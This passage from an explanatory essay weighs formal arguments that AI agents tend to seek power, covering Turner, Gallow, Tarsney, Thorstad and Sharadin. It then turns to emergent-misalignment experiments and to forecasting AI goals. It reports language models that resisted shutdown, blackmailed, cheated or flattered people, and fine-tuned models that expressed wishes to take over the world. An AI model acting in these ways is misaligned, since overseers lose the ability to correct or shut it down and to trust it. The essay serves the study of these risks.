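Here V* is the largest total of discounted rewards the agent can collect from *s* onwards, and E is the average over the possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because power concerns only what the agent can still influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. The left-right example has the same structure, and with uniform rewards the average reward is 1/2 at A and 2/3 at the better of B and C.

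As Thorstad restates them, two of the theorems compare two states, where the futures available from one include a relabelled copy of the futures available from the other. On most reward functions, in the counting sense above, the state with more futures gives at least as much power. An act that leads to more futures also tends to be the best act, provided the agent cannot reach either set of futures by a third act. Models usually represent shutdown as a single state that leads only to itself, so it resembles outcome A, and avoiding it is better on most reward functions.

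Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents who care about the future almost as much as the present will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They do not derive this from the theorems.

In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the counting argument to agents that do not always choose the best act. The agent only has to be *retargetable*, which means that changing its parameters can redirect it to different outcomes. Suppose an agent reaches the outcome with the highest reward 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 15 per cent of the time. If A has the highest reward, the agent goes right only 30 per cent of the time, but if B or C has it, the agent goes right 85 per cent of the time. The agent therefore again usually goes right in two of the three cases. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some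 results more than others, could have a similar effect. Different reward settings might train different goals into a system, and most settings might then produce systems that seek power. They present this as speculation, and the theorems do not supply the evidence it needs about how training selects goals.

### Gallow's three biases

Gallow asks what follows if a superintelligence's desires are sampled randomly from all possible desires. He represents these desires by a utility function over possible worlds. An observer who knows nothing about the desires expects every world to have the same utility, and thinks each world's utility is as likely to be above that expected value by a given amount as below it by the same amount. The observer also learns nothing about one world's utility from another's.

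Under these assumptions, an agent making a single decision between two acts is just as likely to prefer one as the other, however much they differ in the resources or safety they offer. If one act brings a fortune and the other brings nothing, the agent is just as likely to prefer the world in which it passes up the fortune.

When an agent chooses among three or more acts, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. An act's expected utility is a weighted average of the utilities of the worlds it might lead to, and an average of several random numbers usually lies nearer the middle than a single random number does. If the utilities follow the same normal distribution, the spread of an act's possible expected utilities is proportional to √(ΣP(W)²), where P(W) is the probability of each world W if the agent chooses that act. This quantity is 1 for an act with only one possible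 result, about 0.71 for two equally likely results, and 0.5 for four. An act with a wider spread is more likely to have either the highest or the lowest expected utility.

This bias does not obviously favour the means on Bostrom's list. Gallow suggests that self-improvement may leave more to chance, because an agent cannot foresee what it will choose once it is more intelligent. The bias can also be small. In one of his illustrations, the three acts have probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He also proves that each of *n* acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is 25 per cent when there are three acts.

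Two further biases appear when an agent makes several decisions in a row. In Gallow's example, an agent can take the prize offered each day, which ends the game, or wait for a different one the next day. A *resolute* agent compares complete contingency plans at the start and keeps to the one it chooses. If every plan leaves the same amount to chance, each is equally likely to be the best. Only one plan takes the first day's prize, so the agent will very probably wait. A *sophisticated* agent, which predicts its own later choices and reasons backwards from them, is also likely to wait, because it will take the first prize only if it prefers that prize to all the later ones.

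The same reasoning gives the figure of 2/3 in the left-right example. The agent has three complete plans: go left, go right and take B, or go right and take C. Each has a 1/3 probability of being the best. Going right is more likely than going left because two plans begin that way, but neither of those plans is more likely than going left. Similarly, even if many plans begin with acquiring money, a forecaster cannot infer that any particular plan for using it, such as overpowering humanity, is more probable than a harmless one.

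A bias towards having more choices differs from a bias towards staying alive, and can lead an agent to risk death. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. With a limit of ten rounds, the agent has eleven plans, and ten of them begin with playing. An agent that sticks to its plan, and is equally likely to choose any of the eleven, will probably play at least once.

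The remaining bias supports one item on Bostrom's list, that agents will tend to preserve their desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or change its desires in a way that will make it choose *a*. Keeping them leads to whichever of two worlds it now prefers, while changing them leads to a third world, in which it gets *a* with altered desires. This is the left-right example in another form, and if the three worlds' values come from the same distribution, the agent prefers to keep its desires with probability 2/3. Gallow expects this mechanism to work in many other decisions, but not all. For example, an agent that wants only to press a left-hand button as often as possible will change its desires if pressing that button changes them and the new desires will lead it to press another button that changes them back.

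Gallow concludes that the three biases give at most weak support to the claim that a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe by default. He also notes that one outcome can be more likely than another without being likely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are not likely to choose either.

### Power without knowledge of goals

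Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the original idea. He agrees that nobody had yet found a satisfactory general proof that agents tend to seek power by default, and sets out to supply part of one. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is not indifferent between all outcomes. He also assumes that its utility function is random, in the sense that swapping the outcomes doesn't change the odds and no region of possible utility functions has probability zero. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't need to assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

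One position can give an agent every option that another does, and more. Suppose one door leads only to A, while another lets the agent choose between A and B. An agent that prefers B takes the second door, and an agent that prefers A can use either. If half of all agents prefer B, and those that prefer A toss a coin between the doors, three quarters will take the second door. Tarsney proves that in cases like this, random agents are more likely than not to choose the larger set of possibilities.

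The result is stronger if a position expands what an agent can do in every direction. Suppose there are three outcomes. In a weak position, the agent can give any one of them a 50 per cent chance and each of the others 25 per cent. In a strong position, it can give any one an 80 per cent chance and each of the others 10 per cent. Whatever its goal, the agent has a better chance of getting what it likes most in the strong position. Tarsney proves that a random agent will choose such a position with probability 1.

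An agent will also take risks to reach a position from which it is better able to bring about any of the three outcomes. If it values only one of them, and values that one at 1, the weak position is worth 0.5 to it and the strong one 0.8. It will move from the weak position to the strong one if the risk of losing everything is below 37.5 per cent, because at that risk the move is worth 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, the same as staying.

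Tarsney uses these results to derive several items on the traditional list. Staying alive keeps at least as many possibilities open as dying, because a dead agent can no longer influence anything and a living agent can usually get the same result by doing nothing. Free information cannot reduce an agent's options, because the agent can ignore it and act as it would have anyway. This point is closely related to a 1966 theorem by I. J. Good. More money or energy may improve an agent's prospects whatever its goal, though Tarsney considers this connection less secure.

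Gallow had warned that some definitions make it trivially true that power is valuable, such as defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up. Tarsney's definition does not mention the agent's ends, so a forecaster can sometimes tell which position is more powerful without knowing them. But he admits that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs. Information takes time to gather, and money spent on one thing can't be spent on another, so few options will include everything that a rival option offers.

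In the left-right example, going right rules out A. Tarsney therefore considers a broader comparison that lets the forecaster relabel the outcomes. After swapping A with B, going right offers everything that going left offers, plus C. The broader comparison guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to go right as left. If the relabelled possibilities lie strictly inside those of the stronger position, the agent is more likely than not to choose that position, but no longer certain to.

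Tarsney then proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power can predict the choices of every random agent. With four outcomes, his proof uses two positions:

- In the *veto* position, the agent can rule out one outcome, and each of the others then has a probability of 1/3.
- In the *boost* position, the agent can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, and each of the others then has a probability of 1/6.

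Some agents are easy to please and give three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth a utility of 0. A veto is worth 1 to them, because they can rule out the bad outcome, while a boost is worth 5/6. Other agents are hard to please and value only one outcome. To them, a veto is worth 1/3 and a boost is worth 1/2. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of agent is more common cannot say which position a random agent will probably choose. Any definition of power must therefore either leave some positions unranked or give a ranking that does not predict behaviour.

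The difficulty shrinks if an agent has a chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility could prefer any other position. Expected utility also changes smoothly with the available probabilities, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence lets us predict more about a system with a good chance of near-absolute power than about one among many rivals, where seeking power is risky and may rule out other things it wants. An agent may still not seek near-absolute power if it already expects to get most of what it wants, or if it would have to give up a great deal.

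The dispute between Gallow and Tarsney depends largely on what counts as an outcome. Gallow thinks a real agent can care how it reaches a result, so calculating π without interruption and calculating π after conquering the world are different outcomes. If every outcome includes the act that led to it, two acts never lead to the same outcome, so one act can never offer everything that another offers. In that case, none of Tarsney's results that give better than even odds applies, and only the weaker result about relabelled outcomes remains. Tarsney accepts that an agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power might not seek it, so no means would be certain to be chosen. But he argues that observers who know nothing about an agent have no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it. The odds may therefore still favour seeking power, though he leaves a full investigation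 to later work.

### From seeking power to catastrophe

Thorstad makes five objections to using power-seeking theorems as evidence of an existential risk. He calls them premise shifting, the wise fool problem, designer neutrality, threat durability and amorality.

The theorems of Turner and colleagues are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. A machine might resist shutdown without trying to disempower humanity, and it might value its options without doing anything catastrophic to preserve them. Using the theorems to predict disempowerment or catastrophe is therefore premise shifting, which means proving one claim and relying on another.

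Thorstad finds a similar gap in the formal model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares. Their model divides the universe into regions, and the agent weights each region by how much it cares about what happens there. In a simple version, the regions contain bits that the agent can burn for energy or restore by spending energy. The agent burns the bits in regions it doesn't care about if it can use the energy elsewhere. It also takes resources from a region it does care about if the gain elsewhere is large enough. Thorstad accepts the mathematics but finds the result unsurprising, and gives the example that he grinds coffee beans every morning because he cares little for their welfare. If designers gave the region where people live a large weight, the agent would move resources into it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already argued that even then the agent would rearrange the region to suit its own preferences,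 which are unlikely to match complicated human ones. Thorstad observes that this mismatch is an extra assumption that does not follow from their theorems.

The objection about designer neutrality is that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the machine. Counting every way of rearranging its rewards shows what might happen if nobody used any judgement, but a forecaster wants to know what will happen when people try to choose the rewards well. Tarsney's account of the wider argument contains a reply. If agents tend to seek power by default, and training cannot reliably remove that tendency, developers should not be extremely confident, before they release a machine, that it lacks the tendency. This reply holds even if the goals of real machines aren't random, but it requires evidence that the tendency is hard to remove, and Tarsney is unsure how hard that will be.

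Threat durability is about whether the threat has an easy remedy. Thorstad illustrates it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. In each state it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland contains enough states, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it, by the same reasoning that shows most of them favour avoiding shutdown. Supporters of the theorems could accept this, but then engineers would have an easy way to keep machines harmless. Or they could say that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. In that case, the agent's choice depends on how it values the states, and counting them cannot settle what it will do.

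Dreamland exposes a general weakness in counting arguments, which is that their results depend on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. In the left-right example, suppose a modeller divides A into three outcomes that differ only in the colour of the walls. If the rewards of all five outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, the probability that right is best falls from 2/3 to 2/5, even though only the description of the agent's situation has changed. Anyone who bases a prediction on counting therefore needs a reason to treat one list of outcomes as correct.

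The wise fool problem is the objection that these models describe a machine clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to consider the reasons against doing so. Thorstad argues that reinforcement learning captures only part of human thought, and that a superintelligence would need a richer model still. This objection has less force against Tarsney, who assumes only that an agent maximises expected utility and says nothing about how it thinks. The problem of amorality remains, because a sophisticated agent might have moral goals. Someone who meets an old lady in the street could help her, insult her, rob her or murder her. Most of these acts are wrong, but a decent person is still unlikely to commit one, so counting acts is no substitute for knowing an agent's goals. The example gives no reason to expect a superintelligence to be decent, since the orthogonality thesis allows it to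 have nearly any goal.

### What it means to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions the claim that resources help an agent achieve nearly any goal. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it *promotes* one of its goals. So to show that nearly every superintelligence has a dangerous reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources, one must show that acquiring them promotes nearly every goal. Sharadin therefore asks what promoting a goal involves.

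Sharadin concludes that promoting a goal always involves a comparison between two acts. A natural alternative is that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than doing nothing would. Against this, Sharadin describes a job applicant who will get the post if he waits quietly and lose it if he does anything else. Waiting clearly promotes his goal, but it cannot make success more likely than doing nothing, because waiting is doing nothing. On Sharadin's account, waiting *rather than* writing to the employer promotes the applicant's goal.

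An agent with nearly any goal is more likely to succeed if it acquires extreme resources than if it acquires none, so it has a reason to prefer the first option to the second. But this reason is dangerous only if the agent has to choose between those two options. Sharadin compares it to the reason a man called Brett has, whatever else he wants, to cook and eat people rather than poison. That reason makes Brett dangerous only if he has nothing else to eat.

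The pursuit of extreme resources is more worrying, but extreme resources often don't serve a goal better than moderate ones. In Sharadin's example, he can buy a stick of gum just as easily with one dollar as with a million, and the million would get in the way if his goal were to belong to the middle class.

Sharadin also considers an account on which an act promotes a goal by making the world more closely resemble what the agent wants. If someone wants to count all the grains of sand on a beach, counting one more grain promotes the goal, but buying a mining company does not, because it leaves just as many grains uncounted. The company might make a complete count more likely, but appealing to that likelihood means comparing probabilities between different acts again.

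A defender of instrumental convergence can reply that no real agent is certain of success. A machine whose only goal is to obtain a stick of gum might use a million dollars to guard against theft, a power cut or a closed shop, raising its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. Even this tiny gain gives it a reason to acquire the money. The reply is plausible for a pure maximiser with plenty of time. It fails if the goal has a close deadline, if the machine settles for a good enough chance of success, or if acquiring the money creates bigger risks than it removes.

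Some goals, such as calculating as many digits of π as possible, are open-ended, so more resources are always useful. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended, and that even an agent with such a goal may do better to pursue moderate resources, because trying to acquire extreme amounts is harder and can fail more disastrously. His first reply is strong against any claim about nearly all possible goals, but it is less reassuring about the machines people build, which might have open-ended goals even if most possible agents do not. His second reply depends on the agent's abilities. An attempt that would ruin a weak agent might be almost safe for a superintelligence, and Tarsney expects the attraction of power to be strongest for a superintelligence too.

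### What tests on language models could confirm

Researchers now look for convergent means in language models, AI systems that learn from large collections of text. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), for example, uses a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases, to study whether models pursue instrumental goals. In several experiments, language models have resisted attempts to shut them down.

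Experiments can provide evidence that a particular machine fits the theorems' assumptions, by having a goal and choosing means because they serve that goal, but they cannot confirm the theorems. The informal argument predicts that such a machine will resist shutdown, but resistance has other possible explanations. Language models learn from text written by people, who mostly want to stay alive, and from stories in which machines fight to avoid being switched off. A model could imitate these patterns without working out that shutdown would prevent it from achieving anything. It might also have learned during training to finish tasks and treat interruptions as obstacles, or misunderstood which of two conflicting instructions took priority.

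Researchers could separate these explanations by changing the goal while keeping the threat of shutdown. Suppose a model has to finish a set of calculations, and in one version of the test a second machine will complete them if the model shuts down. A model that values its survival only as a means should resist less in that version. It should also accept shutdown once the work is done, and seek it if shutdown is the only way to finish. A model that imitates characters from fiction might resist in all these cases. If the resistance changes with the goal, the means-and-ends explanation becomes more likely, although a model could also have learned from its training text how people adjust their plans to their goals.

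A test of *convergence* also needs many different goals. If a model acquires money when a researcher asks it to become rich, it is only following instructions. It would be more informative if the model acquired money while pursuing dozens of unrelated goals, without any hint that it should, and stopped when the money no longer helped. Even then, the researchers' choice of goals would affect how often they found this behavior, just as the choice of distribution changes the answer in the left-right example from 2/3 to 0.19.

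## Missing premises about goals and circumstances

A forecaster cannot use a valid argument to predict anything if one of its premises is missing. For a superintelligence, premises about what it will want and what circumstances it will act in are especially hard to get. Neither kind follows from definitions or mathematics, for a reason Hume gave in the eighteenth century.

### Hume on cause and effect

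In his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume imagined Adam, newly created, with perfect powers of reasoning but no experience. Adam could not have worked out from the fluidity and transparency of water that it would suffocate him. It isn't contradictory to suppose that people can breathe a clear liquid, so logic alone could not have ruled it out. Hume concluded that people learn what causes what only from experience. Even experience doesn't prove what will happen, because past cases are a guide to future ones only if the future resembles the past, and it isn't contradictory to suppose that it won't.

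The claim that a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe is a claim about cause and effect, and nobody has any experience of superintelligences. Some critics of confident AI forecasts therefore argue that reasoning from the idea of a very intelligent agent cannot justify such forecasts, and that forecasters should rely mainly on how existing systems behave. They can also cite Hume's essay "Of Commerce", which warns against relying on too long a chain of consequences, because something is sure to happen that upsets the reasoning.

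This critique applies equally to people who are confident that a superintelligence will be kind. If they infer this from the nature of intelligence, they are in Adam's position too. Inferring it from the good behaviour of today's chatbots does rely on experience, but of a different kind of system, so they have to assume that the two are similar enough.

Defenders of AI forecasts reply that their arguments combine general theory with evidence. Engineers could plan the first Moon landing because physicists had already tested mechanics on falling bodies and planets. Similarly, an argument that an AI will resist shutdown combines a theory of choice with the observation that companies are building machines to pursue goals. Hume's argument doesn't rule out such reasoning, because the reasoning takes its premises about causes from experience. But the reply is only as good as the tests behind the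 theory. Astronomers had checked mechanics against centuries of precise observations, while the theory of how training gives a machine its goals is young and has failed some of its early tests.

Empiricists also need theory. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) connects Hume's problem with the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all methods of learning from data perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. The courier has taken the motorway on two hundred mornings, but there are as many possible worlds in which it takes the side streets next as worlds in which it takes the motorway again. Those mornings support a forecast only if an observer already considers some of these worlds more likely than others, and that judgement cannot come entirely from the observations.

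### Inferring goals from behaviour

Since definitions don't reveal an agent's goals, a forecaster might try to learn them by watching the agent. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of watching is enough. The paper splits an agent into two parts. A *reward function* R gives each act in each situation a number for how much the agent values it. A *planner* p, which includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes, turns R into the agent's policy π. An observer is looking for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

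The trouble is that many very different pairs produce the same policy. Suppose an observer knows exactly what the courier does in every situation. The observer could read this policy in at least three ways:

- The courier is rational and has a reward function R like Shah's utility function, with 1 for whatever act the policy selects and 0 for every other act.
- The courier is perfectly anti-rational. It has the reward function −R and always chooses the act that it values least.
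- The courier values nothing and simply follows the policy.

At a junction where the policy selects the motorway, −R assigns −1 to the motorway and 0 to the side streets, so a courier that seeks the lowest value takes the motorway, just as a rational courier with R would. More observations can't show which reading is right, because the observer already predicts every act correctly.

R is an artificial reward function, but the same difficulty arises with ordinary goals. The courier that delivers every parcel by noon could be a competent machine that aims to deliver on time, or a machine that aims to avoid delivering on time but plans so badly that it always fails. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function.

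A forecaster who knows an agent's whole policy doesn't need to know its goal as long as the agent stays the same. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post on the same result, compares this case with two physical theories that make identical predictions, and notes that either would serve just as well. But people want to know an agent's goals to predict what it would do if something about it changed. Suppose an engineer replaces the courier's planner with a perfect one. If the courier valued punctual delivery all along, it will go on delivering by noon. If it hated punctual delivery, it will now make every parcel late. Forecasts about superintelligence often have this form, because people observe a weaker system and ask what it would do with much greater ability.

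Someone who has to act for an agent without knowing its reward function also risks a large loss. Suppose a helper must choose between two options, and knows that one is worth 1 to the courier and the other −1, but not which is which. Either choice may be wrong, which would mean a loss of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1, and no other method can guarantee a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general theorem of this kind, due to Tom Everitt and colleagues. For any policy the helper follows, there is some reward function on which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

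Armstrong and Mindermann show that the natural remedy, Occam's razor, doesn't select the sensible reading. Occam's razor is the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Their measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. The rule fails for two reasons.

One reason is that any pair that explains the policy also contains the information needed to compute it, so a program for the pair can be only slightly shorter, if at all, than the shortest program for the policy. Suppose the shortest program for the courier's policy is a million bits long. Perhaps a hundred more bits of instructions would turn it into a program for the reading on which the courier values nothing. The program for the correct reading may be longer than that, but it can't be much shorter. The other reason is that (−p, −R)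 is nearly as simple as (p, R), because a programmer can get from one to the other by adding two minus signs. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what an agent wants from its exact opposite.

These results hold only if the programming language is reasonable, since someone could invent a language in which the correct reading had the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also suspect, but have not proved, that the sensible reading of a human being is much more complicated than the silly ones, because it would have to specify every bias and its strength. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine.

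People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions* that do not come from observation alone. These are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They work reasonably well between people, who have similar brains and lives, but whether they would work for a machine is an open question.

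A superintelligence outperforms people in every domain, so it seems safe to assume that it is not anti-rational, and a forecaster can discard the reading with −R. But even perfectly rational agents with different goals can act alike in every situation anyone has observed. A courier that wants parcels to arrive by noon and one that wants good customer ratings will behave identically until it becomes possible to forge the ratings. In principle, an observer could tell such agents apart by placing them in enough different environments. For a superintelligence, the most important environment to test is one in which it could overpower humanity, and nobody can run that test safely.

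### Deriving goals from training

Besides observing a language model's behaviour, its developers choose its training data and can inspect every number in the network. If a model's goals followed from its training data by some rule, developers could deduce those goals before building it. The best-studied test of this idea is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in general.

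Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 in GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. They *fine-tuned* the model (gave it a small amount of further training) on conversations in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The fine-tuned model sometimes answered questions unrelated to code by praising Nazis, giving malicious advice or expressing a wish to take over the world.

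How often the model gave misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of about 20 per cent on eight questions that the team had selected because they produced interesting behaviour, and 6 per cent on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes two control experiments. The misalignment disappeared when the team removed the flaws from the code, and mostly disappeared when they kept the flaws but had the user ask for them, for example to teach a class on computer security. The misalignment apparently came from the assistant deceiving someone rather than from the bad code itself.

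Many people claimed afterwards that they would have expected this, but the team had surveyed researchers before publishing. *on emergent misalignment*, a review of the debate, quotes Evans as saying that the respondents did not know the results and did not expect them. In the interview he calls it "a little survey" and adds that he knows of no theoretical argument that had predicted the effect. The team found it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). A small survey can't show that nobody could have predicted the result, but it does show that well-informed people had no reliable way to derive it from a description of the data.

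Later experiments found widely varying rates of misaligned answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. On 168 unrelated prompts, each answered eight times, the models gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time, respectively. Training on harmless data can also produce misaligned answers. In experiments in *Position* (2026), a model gave misaligned answers in 54 of 918 coherent responses (5.9 per cent) after training on unusual aesthetic preferences, and in 47 of 1,039 (4.5 per cent) after training on a taste for toilet humour and similar things. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study that found a rate well under 1 per cent in openly available models. These studies used different models, questions and ways of scoring answers, so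 their rates are not directly comparable.

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on code with and without security flaws, then asked them to complete 240 neutral sentences. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model trained on secure code finished it with "end the friendship", while the same model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. The effect recurred in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models showed it consistently, and both were very large. It also tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven open-model training runs that produced it, the researchers could have avoided it by stopping early, after the model had learned at least 90 per cent of the coding task.

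Three other open models showed the effect in one training run but not in a second that differed only in its *random seed*, a number that fixes the random choices made during training. For example, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters lost 2.1 points on a ten-point scale of alignment in one run and 1.0 in the other, and the smaller drop was not statistically significant. No rule based only on the data and the model could have predicted both results exactly. Someone who also knew the seed could in principle calculate the outcome by running the training, but that would mean creating the model whose goals they wanted to predict.

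Small details of the data also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. This effect depended largely on the length of the responses in the new data. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the model repeatedly.

Evans suggests that a language model plays the part of an assistant, and that training on harmful code changes how the model represents that assistant's character. The text on which the model was first trained contains many characters who are generally malicious, but almost none who are malicious about Python code and kind in every other way. This is plausible, but it was proposed after the result was known. Others appeal to the intention that the data imply, or to the training process itself, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) concludes that nobody has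 yet been able to test the rival explanations against each other.

Induction does somewhat better than deduction here. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity as it read a question, recorded before fine-tuning, could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, collected more than 5,000 cases from 17 models, 32 training datasets and 16 kinds of bad behaviour. In each case, the forecaster had to estimate, before any training, the probability that the data would make that behaviour noticeably more common.

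When Chen and colleagues simply asked leading language models to predict whether training would make a behaviour more common, the models did poorly. They scored between 0.48 and 0.65 on a measure of how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which the behaviour increased than to one in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. The researchers then built a forecaster in which one AI reads the training data and rates how strongly and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula, fitted to earlier training runs, combines those ratings with how common the behaviour usually is and how often the model already shows it. This forecaster scored 0.80 on new data and on models more capable than any it had learned from.

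That is well above chance but short of certainty. The researchers measured behaviour with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model behaves in open conversation. The step from their weaker models to their stronger ones is also small compared with the step to a superintelligence. Still, their results contradict the idea that training data can't help predict how a model will turn out.

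### The charge of unfalsifiability

Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that there will be no simple relationship between what developers intend, what training puts into an AI, and what the AI does once it has more power. They compare training to natural selection, which favored reproduction and produced peacocks with enormous tails and people who enjoy ice cream. They conclude that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict" and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

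It is consistent to call an outcome unpredictable and still predict that it will be bad. A person who can't guess the winning number in a lottery with ten million tickets can be almost certain that their own ticket will lose, if the draw is fair. If someone has rigged the draw in favour of one ticket, the number of other tickets is irrelevant. Training is an attempt to rig the draw in favour of human values, so Yudkowsky and Soares need the further premise that training will fail. They have to get that premise from their comparison with evolution.

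In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, three founders of the AI company Mechanize, dispute this premise. They argue that natural selection is a poor comparison for AI training because it can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a neural network during training, changes every connection in the network directly, so they think it is more like how a brain learns. A child raised in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too. On this view, people largely do get what they train for.

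Barnett and colleagues' main complaint is that a theory which makes predictions only about future superintelligences, and none about earlier systems, is "functionally unfalsifiable". Yudkowsky and Soares do offer examples of existing models that blackmailed, cheated or flattered people, and call this the behaviour of a mind with alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all familiar human vices. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a chatbot's claim to be friendly is weak evidence, because its developers trained it repeatedly until it said such things. Barnett and colleagues answer that, by that standard, a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

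Armstrong and Mindermann's result helps to explain the disagreement. Kind words and cookies don't reveal a goal without an assumption about the mind behind them. People can assume that a colleague has ordinary human psychology. Barnett et al. make a similar assumption about language models, while Yudkowsky and Soares refuse to, and friendly conversation is consistent with both views. The comparison with a colleague also omits the point about training, since nobody has spent months adjusting the colleague's brain to make them hand out cookies.

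Commenters on Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum raised other objections. One argued that if the theory implies that certain dangers will appear only in very capable systems, pointing out that nobody has observed them yet doesn't answer it. The commenter added that when researchers produce such behaviour in a laboratory, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. Another considered the question of alien drives a distraction, because a human who became superintelligent might also be dangerous, simply from having selfish preferences that other people don't share.

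The first objection is fair as a point of logic, because a claim about what happens above some threshold doesn't become false when nothing has happened below it. But for the same reason, nothing below the threshold can support the claim, so its defenders need other evidence for the theory. The second objection weakens the reply that a model's vices are only human ones, but anyone who makes it also gives up the claim that training produces something strange, and relies instead on how much power the machine would have.

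Part of the dispute can be tested now. Forecasts such as those of Chen and colleagues do better than chance, so training must have some predictable relationship to preferences. But people do not simply get what they train for, since training on a few thousand examples of faulty code produced a model that expressed admiration for Hitler. The model's character was a recognisably human villain, as Barnett and colleagues might have expected, but no one had intended this. A more informative test would be to repeat forecasts like Chen and colleagues' on each new generation of models. If accuracy fell as models grew more capable, that would support the pessimists' premise, while rising accuracy would make it hard to maintain. Either result would be some evidence about what happens in a superintelligence, though not enough to settle it.

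### Chaos and the game of pinball

A forecaster who knew exactly what an agent wanted and how it would choose could still fail to predict its action because they didn't know some fact about its surroundings. Suppose the courier takes the motorway if the ball in a pinball machine leaves the board on the left, and the side streets if it leaves on the right. The forecaster knows the courier's whole policy, but has to predict which side the ball will leave on before they can predict the route.

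Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how far ahead anyone could predict the game. He simplifies it to a ball moving among three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres, arranged in a triangle with gaps L of 5 centimetres between them. The ball meets no friction, keeps a constant speed and bounces perfectly.

If two possible paths for the ball are parallel and a tiny distance *db* apart, they hit the curved surface of a disk at slightly different points, where the angle of the surface differs by *d*θ = *db*/(R cos θ). A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives, so the two paths leave at an angle of 2*d*θ to each other. After crossing the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2L*d*θ apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1, this distance is at least (2L/R) × *db*, which is 5 × *db*.

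The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If the forecaster begins with an error the size of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, after 12 bounces it is at least 5¹² (about 244 million) times larger, or 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one path might strike the centre of a disk while the other misses it. Systems in which small errors grow exponentially are called *chaotic*.

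Measuring the ball's starting position 1,000 times more accurately lets a forecaster predict only about four more bounces (log 1,000/log 5). With an initial error of a tenth of a millimetre, the forecaster loses track of the ball after about three bounces, and with an error of a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, after seven or eight. Greater intelligence doesn't change this, because the laws of motion in the example are already known and simple, and the forecaster lacks only a sufficiently exact starting position.

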